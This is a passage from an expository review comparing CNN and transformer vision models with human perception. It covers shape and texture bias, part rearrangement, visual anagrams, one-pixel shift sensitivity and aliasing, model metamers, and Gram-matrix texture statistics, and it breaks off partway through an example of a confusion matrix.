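The smaller the patches, the more accuracy a network lost on the stylised pictures, which confirms that larger-scale evidence helps in classifying them. The ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had the same layers as before but a shape bias of 81%, so convolution does not force a network to classify by texture. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the original network, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary pictures raised this to 76.7%.

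### Crops, colours and objectives

Few learners see paintings of every object, so Hermann and colleagues looked for more ordinary causes. They first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn. One test used Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter, which psychologists use to compare perception at two scales. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples.

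The bias toward texture seems to come from how researchers train networks on ImageNet. Standard training takes a random crop of each picture, which can be as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. Such a crop often cuts off most of an object's outline but leaves its texture intact. Replacing random crops with central ones raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then added alterations that resemble natural variation in lighting and focus. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

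| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

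The final network prefers shape without having seen any stylised pictures. It also has lower accuracy on ImageNet, where texture is a useful cue.

The training objective had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained without labels by SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. Most of this difference came from texture answers, which fell from 48.2% to 29.4%, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 17.3%, so shape bias alone can mislead. A supervised network trained with SimCLR's image alterations had an even higher shape bias (40.4%), so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

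Changing the architecture did little to increase shape bias. A ResNet-50 with self-attention in place of every convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. However, the attention covered only a 7×7 window, so its layers were still local. Among the CORnets, CNNs designed to resemble the primate visual system, the version that best matched brain data had a shape bias of 20.3%.

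A texture-biased network can still contain plenty of information about shape. When tested on images whose shape and texture conflicted, a linear classifier trained on the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50 before global pooling, it identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. Shape accuracy dropped after global pooling in ResNet-50 and through the fully connected layers in AlexNet. Two images of the same shape may therefore be much further apart in the last layer than in the one before it.

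### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the cue-conflict test does not isolate texture. An image with the "texture" of a chair still contains pieces of chair outline. The texture also fills the background, so a network that adds up evidence across positions receives much more for the texture than for the shape. Human participants answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it, since a network may favour the more prominent of two conflicting cues even if it could classify images without that cue.

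They measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much accuracy remained. The test used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and airplane. Each photograph had five versions:

- the original;
- a copy cut into a 3×3 grid of tiles in random order, which breaks up the global shape;
- a copy cut into a 6×6 grid of tiles in random order, which also breaks up local shape;
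- a copy smoothed by a filter that blurs fine detail but mostly preserves edges, which weakens texture;
- a grey copy, which removes colour.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, so about four people judged each version. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt further processing. Participants then chose from a list of category names, without icons, or clicked "not clear". The table shows accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

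| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
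| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps four fifths of its accuracy when texture is weak but little more than a quarter after the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of small parts. Modern training of the same layers more than doubles the accuracy kept after the shuffle and brings the CNN level with an ordinary ViT. CLIP, which learned from captions, is closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet is slightly closer. Architecture may still matter, because the CNNs EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and ConvMixer remained much more sensitive to the 6×6 shuffle than the best networks.

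However, the two main treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the edge structure. Shuffling is the stronger treatment, so a larger loss after it is partly to be expected.

The tiles also create false edges. In a 224×224 picture, a 6×6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of 33×33 windows fall entirely inside one tile. With a 3×3 grid, more than 40% do. A BagNet ignores the arrangement of its patches, but after the finer shuffle nearly all of its 33-pixel patches would contain a seam. The standard ResNet-50's collapse is therefore compatible with a network that uses only patches of about that size. It is harder to reconcile with reliance on very fine texture, because the shuffle leaves most 9-pixel patches intact.

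Burgert and colleagues chose most of the photographs by how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them. This gives the networks a high starting point but favours pictures that contain whatever cues a ResNet-50 uses. They also counted a network's answer only if its probability was above 0.5. Counting the most probable category instead raises the standard ResNet-50's score after the 6×6 shuffle from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's from 65% to 75%, nearly the human figure. Some modern training recipes cut pieces out of the pictures, which resembles the shuffle, so part of the gain from modern training may come from training on similar images.

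Texture matters more when the categories are finer. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes, but not for some with distinctive surfaces, such as zebra and corn. The same architecture depended more on texture when trained to classify satellite images, and more on colour when trained on several kinds of medical image.

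Burgert and colleagues disagree with Geirhos and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues' texture pictures for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, so their "texture" included small shapes. In both experiments, the standard CNN relied on evidence from small regions. Burgert and colleagues show that this evidence consists largely of contours, and that better training makes the networks depend on it less.

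### Outlines with rearranged parts

The 3×3 shuffle lowered people's accuracy by only a few per cent, so ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether an observer uses whole shapes. Silhouettes are a better test because they have no interior detail. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reports that CNNs could name about 40% of a set of silhouettes, and takes this as a sign that networks learn human-like shape representations.

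Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, suspected that the networks were recognising pieces of contour. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five guesses for 20 of their 40 black silhouettes. Its wrong guesses for a bear whose outline was mostly straight lines included "warplane" and "studio couch". Straight edges are more common on warplanes than on bears.

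To test this idea, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge. People who had one second to look identified 23% of the rearranged objects and 92% of the saw-toothed ones. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for five of the six rearranged objects and for none of the saw-toothed ones. Its guesses for the saw-toothed objects included curly-haired dogs, presumably because the teeth resembled fur.

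Six images is a small sample, and the saw teeth add a new local feature as well as disturbing the old ones. But two later experiments support the same conclusion. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Baker, Garrigan and colleagues report that networks that had learned to tell squares from circles called a square a circle if its sides were made of small curves. In 2022, Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. According to YFile, York University's news site, they concluded that CNNs do not use configural shape perception, the sensitivity to how parts fit together, as people do. The method can't test symmetrical objects, because flipping half of one changes nothing.

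### Relations between parts

Shape is one kind of relation between parts, and Baker, Garrigan and colleagues asked whether CNNs have difficulty with relations in general. A convolutional filter responds to particular values in one neighbourhood, but any elements can form a square if they are in the right positions relative to one another.

In one experiment, AlexNet was trained to classify two closed shapes in a picture as the same or different. The training set contained 20,000 pictures made from 20 irregular shapes in varying sizes and positions. When only the last layer of the pre-trained network could change, accuracy was 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Apparently, training on ImageNet had not produced features that made the comparison easy. When all the weights could change, the network learned the training task but performed near chance on new shapes.

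In another task, the network had to pick which of two polygons had more sides. It learned to do this for polygons with three to five sides but was at chance for those with six to ten. For a third relation, whether a dot lay inside a closed figure, accuracy reached 74%, and follow-up tests suggested that the network was using some other cue. People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and easily applied them to new pictures.

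These failures could reflect the training sets, because training on only 20 shapes gives a network little pressure to learn a rule that covers all shapes. People have a lifetime of experience with shapes, so the experiments compare very different amounts of experience as well as different visual systems.

Impossible objects pose a related problem. These are drawings in which each corner looks like part of a solid object, but no single object could have all of them. Spotting the contradiction requires comparing distant parts of the drawing. In 2021, Dietmar Heinke and colleagues trained six CNNs to tell possible from impossible objects, but none could do so reliably, although people could.

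Amr Farahat and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023. They scrambled the features inside CNNs and varied the networks' effective receptive fields, and found that the arrangement of features affected classification over fairly long distances, by an amount that depended heavily on the dataset. The networks relied more on arrangement with sketches, which have little texture, than with textured pictures. However, they learned arrangement only up to an intermediate scale, well short of a whole outline. This fits the results of retraining on stylised pictures, since a CNN can use larger structure when smaller structure doesn't solve the task. The findings are not evidence that CNNs can learn abstract relations such as "same", which have to hold for shapes that are new to the network.

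### Perceptual effects as distances

Classification tests force a network to choose a label, which may hide what its similarity space contains. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) avoided labels by restating well-known perceptual effects as comparisons between distances in that space.

In the Thatcher effect, someone turns the eyes and mouth in a photograph of a face upside down. The result looks grotesque, but if the whole photograph is also upside down, it looks almost normal. In terms of distance, the normal and altered faces are far apart when both are upright and closer together when both are inverted. Jacob and colleagues calculated

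$$T = \frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}.$$

If the upright faces are 6 apart and the inverted ones 4 apart, $T$ is 0.2. For raw pixels, $T$ is exactly 0, because turning both photographs upside down moves the differences between them without changing their size. For people, $T$ is positive.

An untrained VGG-16 had no Thatcher effect. A version trained on ImageNet had a positive $T$ in some middle layers and a slightly negative $T$ in the last two. A version trained to recognise faces had a strong effect that grew with depth. All three networks had the same architecture, so this aspect of human-like similarity depended on training with upright faces.

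The table shows how VGG-16 fared on some of the other effects, judged by the distances in its last fully connected layer.

| How people perceive images | Untrained | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right mirror images look more alike than top–bottom ones | No | Yes |
| Differences in length count relative to the lengths compared | No | Yes |
| Changing a figure's global shape makes more difference than changing its small parts | Yes | No |
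| Changes in three-dimensional shape stand out more than equal changes in flat patterns | No | No |
| A partly hidden object looks like the complete one | No | No |

The third row is the most relevant to locality. Jacob and colleagues used 49 figures, each a large shape made of small copies of the same or another shape, much like Navon's letters. People see two figures that differ only in the large shape as less similar than two that differ only in the small ones. The untrained network showed the same pattern, but the trained VGG-16 showed the reverse, and none of the four other trained networks they tested showed the human pattern.

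An untrained CNN favours the large shape even though its filters are all local, and the earlier blurring example suggests why. Replacing small squares with small circles leaves the dark areas in nearly the same places, and filtering and pooling smooth out most of the change. Replacing a large square with a large circle moves whole areas of ink too far for pooling to smooth out. In the networks that Jacob and colleagues tested, the preference for small parts came from training. They suggest this is because ImageNet has some 90 classes of dog, which a network can tell apart only by their details, but they did not test this.

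### Crowding

People also use the arrangement of a whole display when they judge a small detail. An object in peripheral vision becomes harder to identify when others surround it, an effect called crowding. For example, a square drawn around two slightly offset vertical lines makes it harder to tell which way the lines are offset. Adding more squares on either side can make the judgment easier, apparently because people see the squares as a row, separate from the lines.

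A network that combines everything within a region should do worse at the task with every added square. In 2020, Adrien Doerig and colleagues reported that feedforward CNNs did not reproduce the human improvement, and attributed this to the architecture rather than to training. By the time a late layer has a receptive field wide enough to cover the row of squares, earlier layers have already merged the lines with the edges next to them, and later layers in a feedforward network cannot separate them.

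This argument applies to any network that merges neighbouring details early and has no feedback. It is a stronger case for an architectural limit than the cue-conflict results, because retraining removed most of the difference there. However, it concerns one fairly unusual kind of display.

### Visual anagrams

Recent tests are designed to measure the use of whole shape directly, without putting it in conflict with texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square tiles. For one pair, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because the tiles are identical, adding up the evidence from each tile gives the same total for both pictures.

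The test covers nine categories, and a network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2%. The table gives the scores of some of the 86 networks.

| Network | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 33×33 patches | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
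| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |

The BagNets' low scores suggest that the seams between neighbouring tiles were not enough to recognise the objects, since a BagNet could have used them too.

The two ViT-B/16 networks have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but the one trained with captions recognises more than three times as many pairs. Self-attention across the whole image is therefore not enough to make a network sensitive to arrangement. Training on stylised pictures, which greatly raises shape bias, hardly changed the scores. Doshi and colleagues argue that a network can gain shape bias simply by becoming less sensitive to texture, as the figures for SimCLR illustrate.

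They also compared how similarly the networks represented anagram pairs (same tiles, different categories), pairs from the same category with different tiles, and pairs that shared neither tiles nor category. In a ResNet-50, the anagram pairs were the most similar at every layer, so a wolf was closer to an elephant made of the same tiles than to another wolf. The early layers of EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained with captions, showed the same order. From about the middle of the network onwards, pictures of the same category became more similar, and by the last layers sharing tiles made no difference.

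To find out where DINOv2 combines the tiles, Doshi and colleagues restricted its self-attention in one block of layers at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, especially in the middle layers, but changed little when patches could use only more distant ones. The ViT trained on ImageNet labels, which uses arrangement less, also depended less on distant patches. A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that the high-scoring networks keep precise information about position into their deeper layers while long-range exchanges enrich the content of each patch.

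The test appears to be small, since the reported percentages fit a set of 72 pairs, of which the ResNet-50's score would represent about 12. The pictures also imitate paintings in black on a grey background, which may favour networks trained on varied web images over those trained only on ImageNet photographs.

The high scorers that Doshi and colleagues name are also all transformers, and their list of caption-trained networks includes no CNN. The scores therefore show that training makes a large difference within one architecture, but not whether a CNN with the same training would do as well. CLIP's convolutional versions would be obvious ones to test, since they matched its transformers on the odd-one-out task once researchers fitted a linear map.

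Captions are unlikely to be the only way to learn whole shapes, since DINOv2 learns without them and children recognise objects before they can read. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) trained general-purpose models on recordings of what human adults and newborn chicks see, and the models developed shape perception. Removing one kind of experience at a time showed that the decisive kind was varied views linked in time, like those an animal sees as it moves around an object. ImageNet consists of separate photographs, so a network trained on it never receives such a sequence.

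## Image changes that networks and people register differently

Anyone can see that a picture has new surfaces or rearranged tiles, but networks can register changes that people can't see, such as a shift of one pixel. Some other changes barely affect a network's activations but turn a photograph into what people see as noise.

### Why strides break shift invariance

Strides greater than 1 keep a CNN from being exactly invariant to shifts, even with global pooling. A layer with stride 2 keeps only every second response (subsampling), so a one-pixel shift changes which responses it keeps.

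*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 as an example. Taking the maximum of each neighbouring pair gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Max-pooling with stride 2 then keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values. If the row moves by one place, the layer keeps the other four values. The table also shows the result of blurring with the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 between the maximum and the subsampling.

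| Operation | Original row | Row shifted by one | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, then subsampling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Maximum, blur, then subsampling | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

Without the blur, even global average pooling gives different results for the two rows. Signal engineers call this aliasing. A fine pattern that is sampled too sparsely turns into a coarser one, as when a wheel in a film seems to spin backwards. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples for each cycle of the finest pattern in a signal. Blurring before sampling removes the patterns that are too fine, so it is called anti-aliasing.

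Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that global pooling is exactly invariant to image shifts if interpolating between the responses that remain after subsampling rebuilds the full feature map. Each remaining response then adds a copy of the same fixed bump to the full map, so the sum of the full map is a constant times the sum of the remaining responses. Shifting the image moves the full map without changing its sum, so the sum of the remaining responses doesn't change either.

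Blurring before subsampling guarantees invariance to shifts only if every later step is linear. Azulay and Weiss blur a row containing a single 1 with the filter (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). Subsampling then gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the 1 and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next, and both sum to 8. If a later step keeps only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6. Whether a blurred network is invariant therefore depends on its learned weights and thresholds.

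### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

Azulay and Weiss tested six pre-trained CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to measure how often a change of one pixel alters a network's top prediction. When they moved a crop by one pixel diagonally, the top prediction of three networks changed for 6% to 7% of the pictures. When they shrank the picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the predictions of the same three networks changed for 18% to 20%. The highest rates in the study were close to 30%. People can't see the difference between the two versions.

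Training explains much of this variation. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers show the dog's face in the middle. A network can therefore fit its training set while being invariant only for pictures of that kind. Predictions hardly ever changed for test pictures that closely resembled the training pictures, but they changed almost 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Training on shifted copies helped mainly with the kinds of shift used in training. A small CNN without any subsampling was exactly invariant and about as accurate as the ordinary version (around 80% on CIFAR-10), but computing every response takes too much computation for large pictures.

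Adding a blur before subsampling takes little computation. In Zhang's tests on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gave two randomly shifted versions of a picture the same label 89.2% of the time without the blur and 91.3% with it. Its accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring discards information. AlexNet's consistency improved more, from 78.2% to 82.5%. But Azulay and Weiss found that the blurred networks still changed their labels about 15% of the time for shrunken pictures.

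Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested newer networks on a more natural shift. They cut a 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel picture and moved the square by one pixel, which resembles turning a camera slightly. They recorded whether the label changed and whether the picture's nearest neighbour among about 1,300 pictures of the same class changed. "Worst" in the table means that a change counts if any possible one-pixel shift causes it.

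| Network | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Nearest neighbour changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a large recent CNN | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC, an alias-free CNN | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

Labels have become fairly stable, but the fine ordering of pictures by similarity has not. The last column is a harsh test, because many pictures of one class may be almost equally close to the test picture, and a tiny change can then alter which one is nearest. With a random shift instead of the worst one, DINOv2's nearest neighbour changed for 15% of pictures. Still, a prototype network could explain its decisions differently for two photographs that look identical.

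Removing convolution does not solve the problem. In an ordinary vision transformer, the worst shift changed the nearest neighbour of 62.8% of pictures, more than in any network in the table. The transformer's patches have fixed borders, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) presents a transformer without this weakness, which blurs before each subsampling step and compares channels across the whole image instead of comparing patches. After a random shift, its predicted label stayed the same for more than 99% of pictures, compared with 84% to 91% for the ordinary versions, at about the same accuracy. Training the larger model took 487 hours, compared with 69 for its ordinary version.

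Those shifts were cyclic, meaning that pixels pushed off one side of the picture reappear on the other. AFC is almost perfectly stable under cyclic shifts, but the table shows that its output still changes under camera-like ones, which bring in a new strip of the scene. Shifman and Weiss therefore changed the network's input rather than the network. Their method scores every possible crop with a fixed rule and passes the highest-scoring one to the network. Two photographs that differ by a small shift usually contain the same highest-scoring crop, so the network receives identical pixels. Even with a random filter as the rule, DINOv2's nearest neighbour changed for only 5.3% of pictures after the worst shift, and its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

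Aliasing also affects LPIPS, the similarity measure built on CNN activations. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) attributes LPIPS's shift sensitivity to features that depend on position. One of its remedies reduces the first layer's stride from 4 to 2, then blurs and subsamples to make up the difference. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) warns that image-quality measures can count invisible shifts as severe errors, and that standard benchmarks often don't reveal this.

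### Changes in size

Convolution applies the same filter at every position but not at every size. A filter that responds to a small wheel will respond differently to a wheel twice as large, so an ordinary CNN has to learn tolerance to size from examples. People, by contrast, can recognise an unfamiliar character at very different sizes after seeing it only once.

In *Beyond neural predictivity*, Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues compared ordinary CNNs with a modernised version of HMAX, an older model of the ventral stream. HMAX analyses an image at many sizes and pools responses from neighbouring sizes, much as a CNN pools neighbouring positions. They trained the networks on objects at one size and tested them at seven, spanning roughly a factor of two. The CNNs lost much of their accuracy away from the training size, while HMAX's accuracy stayed stable. Unlike the CNNs, HMAX also matched people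 at recognising Korean characters at new sizes after a single example.

The researchers also measured how far each model's preference for certain curves drifted as shapes changed size, a test based on recordings from monkey V4. The drift was 0.08 for HMAX, 0.16 for a vision transformer, 0.61 for AlexNet and 0.75 for ResNet-18. However, HMAX had an extra training objective that rewarded similar activations at neighbouring sizes, so the results do not separate the effect of its architecture from that of its training.

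### Images that match inside a network

Shifts and changes of size test whether a network is insensitive to differences that people ignore, and model metamers test the reverse. These are images that produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at some layer of a network. People then try to recognise them.

If a layer only adds two inputs, it gives the same output for (1, 3) and (2, 2), and no later layer can recover the difference. The set of images that a feedforward network represents identically can therefore grow with depth but never shrink.

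In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by starting from random noise. They compared the network's activations for the noise and for a photograph at a chosen layer, calculated how each pixel affected the difference, and adjusted the pixels to reduce it while keeping the network's weights fixed. They accepted the result only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of two random pictures match each other, and if the network gave the result and the photograph the same label.

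Participants saw each image briefly, followed by a noise mask, and chose which of 16 categories the object belonged to. The researchers used this task because participants in a same-or-different task could have spotted irrelevant differences. The experiments covered five standard networks trained to recognise objects and five trained on larger datasets. People recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. They recognised fewer from deeper layers and were near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise, although the networks still recognised them.

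The researchers then tried several ways of making metamers easier for people to recognise.

| Change to the network | Effect on human recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Some gains at middle layers, but still near chance at the last |
| Training on stylised pictures, which reduces texture bias | None |
| Adversarial training | Clear gains, including at late layers |
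| Training with random disturbances of the same size | No comparable gain |
| Less aliasing in AlexNet | Large gains at middle layers, little at the last |

Adversarial training computes a tiny change to each picture that pushes the network towards a wrong label, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. This made metamers more recognisable than the other changes did, but metamers from these networks' late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Resistance to adversarial changes is probably not itself the cause, because it did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were among adversarially trained networks. People also recognised metamers from an AlexNet with less aliasing far more easily than those from a version with a first stage modelled on V1, although the network with less aliasing was no more resistant.

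The test can show that a network differs from human vision, but passing it doesn't show that the two match. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and they tended to recognise the metamers that people recognised. Much of what a network is insensitive to therefore seems to be specific to that network. If the mismatch with people came mainly from locality and weight sharing, CNNs should recognise one another's metamers more often, since they share both properties. Aliasing is a partial exception, because it is an architectural feature and reducing it made middle layers more human-like.

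### Sensitivity to small changes

Most small changes to a picture alter a network's activations at least slightly. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer describes these effects. It has a row for each unit and a column for each pixel, and each entry is the rate at which that unit's activation changes with that pixel. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for a picture $x$, a small change $v$ to the pixels gives

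$$f(x+v) \approx f(x) + Jv, \qquad \|f(x+v)-f(x)\|^2 \approx v^\top J^\top J\,v.$$

The second expression is the squared distance that the picture moves in the layer's similarity space.

Consider a layer with two units and a picture of two neighbouring pixels. The first unit subtracts the second pixel from the first, and the other unit takes a tenth of each pixel and adds them:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & -0.99 \\ -0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

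Brightening both pixels by 1 gives a squared response of 0.04. Brightening one and darkening the other by 1 gives a squared response of 4, although the two changes are equally large in the picture. The layer is therefore 10 times as sensitive to the difference between the pixels as to their overall brightness. These two changes are the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, the directions in which the layer responds least and most, respectively.

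If every unit has independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, $J^\top J$ is also the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well an observer with access to the noisy activations could detect each change. It therefore predicts just-noticeable differences. For an observer who used only this layer, the just-noticeable brightening of both pixels would be 10 times as large as the just-noticeable opposing change.

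In 2017, Alexander Berardino and colleagues tested this prediction with eigen-distortions, the changes to a photograph that a model should find easiest and hardest to detect. They measured how strong each change had to be before people noticed it. If a model matches human vision, people should notice its easiest changes at low strength and its hardest only at high strength. VGG-16's early layers matched people better than its late ones. However, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) report in *MAME* that models that mimicked early visual processing, such as that in the lateral geniculate nucleus (the relay between the retina and V1), came closer to human sensitivity than standard CNNs.

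Eigen-distortions come from one model at a time, so two models may produce similar ones. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) instead searches for the pair of changes, $u$ and $v$, that best separates a whole set of models. For a model $n$ with Fisher information matrix $I_n$, it calculates

$$r_n = \log\big(u^\top I_n u\big) - \log\big(v^\top I_n v\big),$$

which is high if the model is much more sensitive to $u$ than to $v$. An algorithm then adjusts the two changes, keeping both at the same fixed size, to make $r_n$ vary as much as possible between models.

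For the two-pixel layer, with $u$ as the opposing change and $v$ as the shared brightening, $r$ is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. A layer with the opposite preference would score −4.6, and one that responded equally to both would score 0. Researchers could score a person on the same scale by measuring detection thresholds for the two changes. If the person needed a brightening 10 times as strong as the opposing change to notice it, the score would be 4.6. Two thresholds for each photograph would then be enough to find the models closest to that person.

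### Texture statistics without position

People can see that two patches of gravel have the same texture even though no stone is in the same place. A common way to capture this with a CNN is the Gram matrix, which Leon Gatys and colleagues applied to texture in 2015. If $F_{im}$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $m$, the matrix has the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix is large if channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. Suppose one channel gives 1, 0, 2 at three positions and another gives 0, 3, 1. The entries are 5 for the first channel with itself, 10 for the second with itself and 2 for the pair. Rearranging the positions, so that the channels give 2, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 3, leaves all three entries the same. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur.

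Gatys and colleagues generated textures by adjusting the pixels of a noise image until its Gram matrices at several layers matched those of an example. The result is a metamer for these statistics, and it often looks like another sample of the same material.

Kamao and colleagues used Gram matrices to measure human sensitivity directly. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found the main ways its Gram matrices at three layers vary between photographs. They then altered a photograph in one of these ways, and eight people tried to tell the altered version from the original. The alteration became weaker after two correct answers in a row and stronger after each mistake, so it settled near the level people could just detect.

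People needed the largest changes, measured in contrast or in LPIPS, to notice alterations based on the first layer. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less human-like than its later processing. The metamer results concern a different property. Early layers keep nearly all the information in a picture, so people recognise their metamers, but the layers may still give fine patterns more weight than people do. The pictures also appeared 4 to 12 degrees from the point of gaze, where vision is coarser. People's thresholds for the first layer were higher at 8 and 12 degrees than at 4, so the mismatch might be smaller in central vision.

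*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether CNNs that are better models of the visual system also represent textures more as people do. The researchers used 5,640 photographs of textures, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven", and 12 CNNs trained on ImageNet. They calculated the distances between the photographs' Gram matrices at five layers of each network, used an algorithm to group the photographs into 47 clusters, and measured how much the clusters revealed about the human classes.

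Perfect agreement would give about 5.5 bits, but the best layer of any network reached only about 2.7. Deeper layers generally did better. Brain-Score is a set of benchmarks for how well networks predict neural recordings and behaviour in object recognition. Correlations between the networks' best results and their Brain-Scores ranged from −0.26 to −0.03, and none was significant.

With only 12 networks, a correlation would need to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected. Still, all the correlations were slightly negative, so there is no sign that a higher Brain-Score goes with more human-like textures. The human classes are also only a rough guide to perceived similarity, because two striped surfaces count as the same texture even if one is a zebra's coat and the other a deckchair.

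## Which categories are confused, and in which direction

The distance between two images is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether an observer mistakes cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. People's mistakes can be asymmetric in this way, as Tversky found with letters. Accuracy is even less informative, because it reflects only how many mistakes an observer makes, not what they were.

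### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has a row for each true category and a column for each answer. The table gives the matrices of two invented observers who each see 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 bottles.

| True category | A answers cat, dog, bottle | B answers cat, dog, bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70, 16, 14 | 55, 0, 45 |
| Dog | 14, 70, 16 | 0, 55, 45 |
| Bottle | 16, 14, 70 | 0, 0, 100 |

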